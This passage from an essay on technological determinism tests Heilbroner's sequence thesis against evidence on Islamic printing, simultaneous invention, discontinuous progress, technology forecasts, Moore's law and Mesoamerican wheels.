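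Lack of skill does not seem to have been the main obstacle to a printing press in the Islamic lands. Bulliet thought that carving raised letters in tin would have been impossibly laborious, so he proposed that the printers had used clay moulds. Richardson disagrees, because engravers at the mints were already doing similar work. They fitted as many as 150 words on a coin that was rarely more than three centimetres across, and some stamped whole words into the die with a single punch, a technique close to movable type. If she is right, much of the necessary skill existed, yet no local printing press followed. Heilbroner's constraints can explain why something is impossible at a given time, but to explain why people don't do something that is possible, he has to turn to the social conditions in his list of concessions.

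Richardson also objects to judging Islamic printing by the standard of Gutenberg's press. Historians who ask why a society "failed" to move from block printing to presses assume that printing develops along a single path and that Europe was further along it. That assumption is close to the sequence thesis, so the "failure" cannot serve as evidence for that thesis.

The history of the wheel is harder to fit into an ordered progression. Castro and Yazdani (2023), in *Camel Caravans as a Mode of Production in Postclassical Afro-Eurasia*, interviewed Bulliet about the spread of the camel trade. West Asia had used wheeled transport in the Roman and Sasanid periods, but camel caravans largely replaced it around 500 CE. Heilbroner could reply that a camel may be better than a cart in dry country with little vegetation, and that people who stop using a technique may still be able to use it. This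 would save the sequence thesis only if a stage is defined by what a society is able to make, whereas much of the essay defines stages by the machines in general use.

Peter Perdue, a historian of China, compared agriculture in China, medieval western Europe and eighteenth-century Russia. Martin reports that neither technology, population nor class structure was by itself the driving force in these cases. Perdue proposed an "equilibrium" model in which several factors reinforce each other. The model counts against any theory that makes technology the prime mover, but Heilbroner had given up that claim by the end of his essay, and technology as a mediating factor could be one part of Perdue's equilibrium. The model also makes the social-effects thesis harder to test, because if technology, population and class structure change together, it is hard to tell how much of the result is due to technology.

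### Dafoe's mechanism and determinism today

In "On Technological Determinism," published in *Science, Technology, & Human Values* in 2015, the political scientist Allan Dafoe described "technological determinism" as mainly a critic's term, which scholars used to dismiss certain kinds of claims. Their disapproval has had little effect on public debate. In "Is the AI 'Revolution' the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?" (*Technology and Society*, 2026), the historian G. Pascal Zachary complains that virtually every influential American who speaks about AI presents it as, at some level, out of control.

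Dafoe wanted scholars to take determinism more seriously. He cited Heilbroner's essay for the cumulative nature of technology, the most defensible part of the sequence thesis. New techniques build on old ones, so some have to come before others. He then proposed that military and economic competition could push societies along similar paths. A state that refuses an effective weapon may lose a war to one that accepts it, and a firm that refuses a cheaper process may lose its customers. People are free to choose, but choices that leave them weaker tend to disappear over time.

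Heilbroner used economic competition to explain why technology looked like an outside force under capitalism, but he excluded weapons at the start of the essay. Adding military rivalry extends his argument to societies without free markets. It may also help to explain why the Soviet Union adopted a technical base so like that of its capitalist rivals, a similarity he noticed but did not explain.

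Competition also offers an answer to Misa's problem of scale. A close study of one firm or government will find real decisions and alternatives, while a study of many over a century may find that only a few of those alternatives lasted. Dafoe thought that constructivists and determinists could each be right under different conditions, the most important being the scale of analysis.

The mechanism gives Heilbroner only limited support. It depends on strong rivalry and on a technique that gives its users a large enough advantage. Printed amulets, for example, probably gave no state much reason to fear its neighbours. Competition also favours whatever works best in local conditions, which in the deserts of West Asia was apparently the camel. The mechanism can therefore explain why societies under similar pressure adopt similar techniques, and why refusing them puts a society at a disadvantage.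 It gives less support to the idea that techniques must arrive in one particular order, which still rests on Heilbroner's constraints of knowledge and skill.

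## Testing the three signs: simultaneous invention, few leaps, predictability

Heilbroner's case for a fixed order relied on his three signs as well as the constraints of knowledge and skill. Since 1967 researchers have counted or measured something close to each sign, which makes it possible to test whether the signs are true. Even a true sign might not favour a single path over a branching one, which is a harder problem for Heilbroner.

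### Simultaneous invention

Lists of simultaneous inventions predate Heilbroner's essay. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, listed 148 inventions that two or more people had made independently at about the same time. They concluded that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions exist, whoever the inventor is, but that nobody can know it in advance. Heilbroner could accept only the first conclusion, since he thought technology was predictable. By 1961 Merton had collected more than 250 cases, according to Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*.

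Clancy, in *How common is independent discovery?*, points out that lists of simultaneous inventions show only that duplication is possible. Their compilers looked for duplicates and did not survey inventions in general, so the lists don't show how often duplication happens.

The lists also depend on what counts as the same invention. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, defines a multiple as two or more people independently expressing a "similar" theory, form, model or invention, and critics object that compilers often put different devices under one name. Potter, for example, counts the steam turbines invented by Carl Gustaf Patrik de Laval in 1882 and Charles Parsons in 1884 as a multiple, although he notes that they were of different types. A narrower definition would make them two separate inventions. This matters for Heilbroner's argument because two designs for one job look more like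 evidence that technology can take several paths than that it must follow one.

Potter tried to estimate how often more than one person works on the same invention, using a list that was not compiled with duplicates in mind. He took the roughly 190 inventions from between 1800 and 1970 in Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions and looked for other people who had described a workable mechanism, seriously tried to build one, or succeeded or nearly succeeded. He found some such effort for 105 of the inventions (55%). For 72 (38%), more than one effort succeeded or came close. The rates varied little between fields or over time. Multiple invention is therefore very common among famous inventions, but less common than Lemley suggests in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, where he writes that surveys find it in almost all significant new technologies.

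Simultaneous discovery is far less common among ordinary discoveries. Clancy estimates from a 1966 survey of scientists that someone else reached the result first in about 2.5% of research projects. A study of structural biology found that more than one team worked on 2.9% of proteins, and rival inventors disputed about 0.02% of American patents. Important problems probably attract more people. The proteins that several teams worked on led to papers with 26 citations over five years, compared with 17 for the rest.

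Even a high rate of simultaneous invention can arise by chance. The historian of science Derek de Solla Price imagined 1,000 people who each choose one of 1,000 apples at random. Each person has a 999 in 1,000 chance of missing a particular apple, so the chance that everybody misses it is 0.999^1000, or about 0.368. About 368 apples are therefore chosen by nobody. A similar calculation shows that about 368 are chosen by exactly one person, which leaves about 264 chosen by two or more.

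Of the 632 apples picked, 42% have more than one picker. This is close to Potter's 38%, but only by coincidence, since nobody knows how many inventors there are for each possible invention. With 50 pickers and the same 1,000 apples, people would pick about 49 apples and only about one of those twice, which is roughly Clancy's rate for scientific papers. The amount of duplication in this model depends on how many people are looking and how many things there are to find, not on the apples being in any order.

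The example also weakens Merton's view that a discovery made only once needs special explanation. In Price's example, 368 apples are each picked by only one person, and chance alone is enough to explain this.

Price's example assumes that the apples are already ripe. Chance can explain why two people choose the same problem, but not why both can solve it in the same decade after centuries when nobody could. Potter reports that seven men in four countries discovered stainless steel without knowing of each other. They could do this because they used much the same materials and methods, and this part of Heilbroner's inference is sound.

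Duplication, then, shows that a next step was possible, but not that it was the only one. In Potter's account of electricity, once people began to understand its properties, many thought of using it to send signals, produce motion and make light. Each idea had several inventors, so each counts as evidence of a frontier. Yet the same body of knowledge made the telegraph, the motor and the lamp possible, and the duplication doesn't show that any of them had to come first.

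Inventions can also appear long after they become possible. In another study, which (Roughly) Daily excerpts, Potter estimated when each of a set of inventions could first have been made without much difficulty. Thirty appeared more than a century after that date, 29 of them before 1900. Of the 60 inventions after 1900, none appeared more than 50 years after that date, and three-quarters appeared within ten years of it. If these estimates are right, the order in which inventions became possible is a fair guide to the order in which they appeared in the twentieth century, but a poor one for the age of the hand-mill.

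### Few leaps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) is the closest thing to a test of the absence of leaps. The research group undertook it to help judge whether artificial intelligence was likely to improve abruptly.

The researchers chose measures of performance, such as the longest bridge span or the pounds of cotton one person could gin in a day, and worked out how fast each had been improving. They then expressed any jump as the number of years by which it was ahead of the trend. Suppose a measure stood at 600 five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, so that the trend would put it at 610 today. If a new machine reaches 800, it is 190 units ahead, a jump of 95 years.

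*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) examined 38 trends and found at least one jump of more than ten years in 20 of them and of more than a hundred years in 15. In some of these, the earlier trend was too noisy or patchy for the jump to mean much. Only 12 trends had a clear jump of more than a hundred years, and ten events caused all of these jumps. Such jumps made up about 14% of the progress in an average trend. These figures probably overstate how often technology leaps, because the researchers chose trends that looked likely to contain jumps.

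The ten events are an Egyptian pyramid, the steamship *Great Eastern*, the first two transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, a high-temperature superconductor, the Paris Gun of the First World War, the atomic bomb and the intercontinental missile. Three are weapons, which Heilbroner had excluded, and none of the ten is a machine for making goods. Eli Whitney's cotton gin, much closer to Heilbroner's subject, was 10 to 25 years ahead of its trend, but Grace does not count it as a clear departure because the data are so poor. Heilbroner's "fairly smooth" profile therefore holds up reasonably well for production, though there are few cases to test it on.

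Whether an advance looks like a leap also depends on what people measure. Ocean liners had been getting slightly faster for about eighty years when, in 1919, two airmen crossed the Atlantic at about four times the record speed. Aeroplanes had been improving since 1903, but none of that improvement affected the Atlantic record until they could fly some 1,600 miles without landing.

Heilbroner wrote that advances look incremental "particularly in retrospect", and the flight shows why he needed the qualification. In 1919 someone who followed only the shipping records would have seen a leap, while a historian of aviation sees sixteen years of preparation. The historian has the better explanation. But historians also use hindsight to pick out the earlier machines that led to the successful one. If they leave out abandoned designs, the path will look smoother and straighter than it was.

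Even if technology does advance in small steps, it could still branch. Heilbroner compared technology with nature, which he said "makes no sudden leaps", but the comparison undermines his argument. Biological evolution proceeds mostly by small changes, and it has produced oaks and octopuses from common ancestors.

A leap does not rule out a fixed order either. Over about a thousand years, explosives went from roughly half the power of TNT, weight for weight, to twice its power. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. AI Impacts estimates that this single step equaled around seven thousand years of progress, yet nobody could have taken it before physicists understood fission. Heilbroner's own examples of electricity and atomic power are also good evidence that knowledge limits technology, but they have little to do with the size of the steps.

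### Predictability

In 1967, the year of Heilbroner's essay, the futurist Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations as very likely by the end of the century. Their thirty-three-year horizon is within the range Heilbroner had in mind.

Richard Albright later asked eight technical experts to rate the forecasts on a five-point scale: "Bingo" (a remarkable prediction that had come true), "Okay", "Not Yet", "Oops" and "What?". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was "Okay" or better. Muehlhauser (2016) reports in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"* that about 45% met that standard. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates, and Muehlhauser concludes that they were hugely overconfident. Their list supports Heilbroner's literal claim that experts are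 willing to predict, but it is much weaker evidence that they can do so accurately.

Accuracy varied widely between fields. Albright (2002), in *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?*, divided the forecasts into nine fields and found that about 80% were correct in computers and communication, but no more than 50% in any other field. Widespread business use of computers and direct satellite broadcasts to homes were among the best-rated forecasts. Forecasts of human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining did badly. Fye (2013) also found that forecasts about computers and robots were more accurate than others, but could not explain why from the data.

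We can't easily tell how impressive even the successful forecasts are. Muehlhauser notes that nobody polled other experts in 1967, so we don't know how obvious each forecast seemed. Lasers and communications satellites already existed, and predicting more uses for a working device is easier than predicting the device.

One of the best-rated forecasts fits Heilbroner's remark that modern forecasters predict functions more than specific machines. Kahn and Wiener expected cheap, high-capacity communication, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes", without committing to a method. That made the forecast safer, but it also allowed for several routes to the same result. Albright's panel judged whether each innovation had arrived by 2000 and did not assess the order in which they arrived.

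The best case for predictability comes from Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles every year or two. In *Moore's Law and Technological Determinism* (2005), the historian of computing Paul Ceruzzi used it to challenge the view, held by most historians of technology, that social and political forces shape technical change. The growth rate had stayed nearly constant since the 1960s, and the upheavals of that decade had no visible effect on it. Ceruzzi suggested that the emperor of social construction might have no clothes. In a later post for the IT History Society, *Moore's Law Again, and a (Possibly) Naked Emperor*, he said he didn't believe this and had meant to provoke, but still found the growth curve unnerving.

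However, a steady curve can have a social cause. Mollick (2006) describes how companies turned predictions from Moore's law into production goals, so that meeting the goals confirmed the law. IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* explains that they needed a common goal because many organisations contribute to making a chip, each depends on the others, and none can see everything the others are doing. A published schedule lets them all prepare for the same next generation. This is very close to Heilbroner's technological congruence, except that the industries arranged it on purpose.

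People's expectations therefore helped to produce the regularity, but Moore's law is not just a convention, because firms cannot meet a target that physics or engineering makes impossible. The law also tracks a single quantity in one kind of device. It shows that the pace of a technology can be predictable for decades, but not which technologies must come before others.

### The forecasts in the 1967 essay

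Only one of Heilbroner's several forecasts, the automatic factory, was about a next stage of production. He said it was no "mere fantasy", and he was right about the direction. Some plants now run for long periods with almost nobody on the floor, though many others still depend on large workforces. The prediction was fairly safe, since he could already see semi-automated plants.

His forecast that the computer would bring the technician and the bureaucrat has also proved roughly right. Computing created large technical occupations, and big administrative organisations survived. But such organisations were common before the computer, so their survival doesn't show that the computer required them. He was wise not to choose between the capitalist and the commissar. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, Russia turned to private ownership while most of its factories kept their old equipment,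 which supports his view that technology leaves a society's politics open.

Heilbroner expected technical change to continue at an undiminished and very likely faster pace. He was plainly right about computing. Whether he was right about technology as a whole depends on how pace is measured. Grace counted nine events since 1900 that caused clear jumps, including jumps equal to less than a century of progress at the earlier rate, and seven of the nine had happened by 1960. But leaps are a poor guide to pace, since computing could improve very rapidly under Moore's law without them.

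Heilbroner's worst forecast was about institutions, and it was less accurate than his forecast about the factory. He reasoned from what technology would require of society, and expected market forces to lose ground and "pressures" to build for more organisation and deliberate control. But from the late 1970s the United States and Britain deregulated major industries, and China and the former Soviet bloc moved from planning towards markets. A defender could reply that he predicted only pressures, and that these existed but governments resisted them. Large companies and states have also gained new ways to monitor people.

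### Societies that developed apart

Most of this evidence comes from inventors who could learn from one another or from the same books. Societies that developed separately would be a stronger test, because if they made inventions in the same order, borrowing could not explain it.

Clancy describes two periods when scientists were partly cut off from each other. During the First World War, scientists on each side lost much of their access to the other side's journals. The share of their citations that went to enemy work fell by 85%, and the titles of the two sides' papers became steadily less alike. During the Cold War, Soviet and American mathematicians developed different specialities. The Harvard mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on one problem for 20 years before he asked a Soviet colleague, whose countrymen had done a lot of work on such problems. These scientists had started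 from the same body of knowledge and were never completely cut off, yet they drifted apart. Clancy thinks that the main trunk of science and technology would probably grow in much the same way if history ran again, but not the branches and twigs.

The separation of the Americas from Eurasia lasted much longer. Archaeologists in Mexico have found small clay animals that roll on wheels and axles, made centuries before the Spanish arrived. Their makers clearly understood the principle of the wheel, but archaeologists have found no evidence that anyone in ancient Mesoamerica used wheeled vehicles. A common explanation is that the region had no horses or oxen to pull a cart, and that much of the ground was steep or densely forested.

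Heilbroner could treat the figurines like Hero's steam engine, as a discovery that a society did not apply. But Mesoamericans built large cities and stone pyramids and developed writing without carts, while in Mesopotamia wheeled vehicles appeared at roughly the same time as the first cities and writing. Wheeled transport was therefore not a stage that every society had to pass through to develop cities and writing. Mesoamericans probably went without carts because the region had no animals suited to pulling them, which is neither a technical nor a social cause.

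In both regions, however, farming came before cities, because cities need food that other people grow. Developments came in the same order in both regions where one depended on another, but the order can differ where there is no such dependence. This fits Heilbroner's constraints better than his "one and only one grand avenue".

Comparisons of this kind cannot settle the part of the sequence that interested Heilbroner most, the rise of steam-powered industry. It began in Britain, and other countries adopted it with British machines, British engineers or knowledge of what the British had done. Historians have no independent industrial revolution to compare with Britain's.
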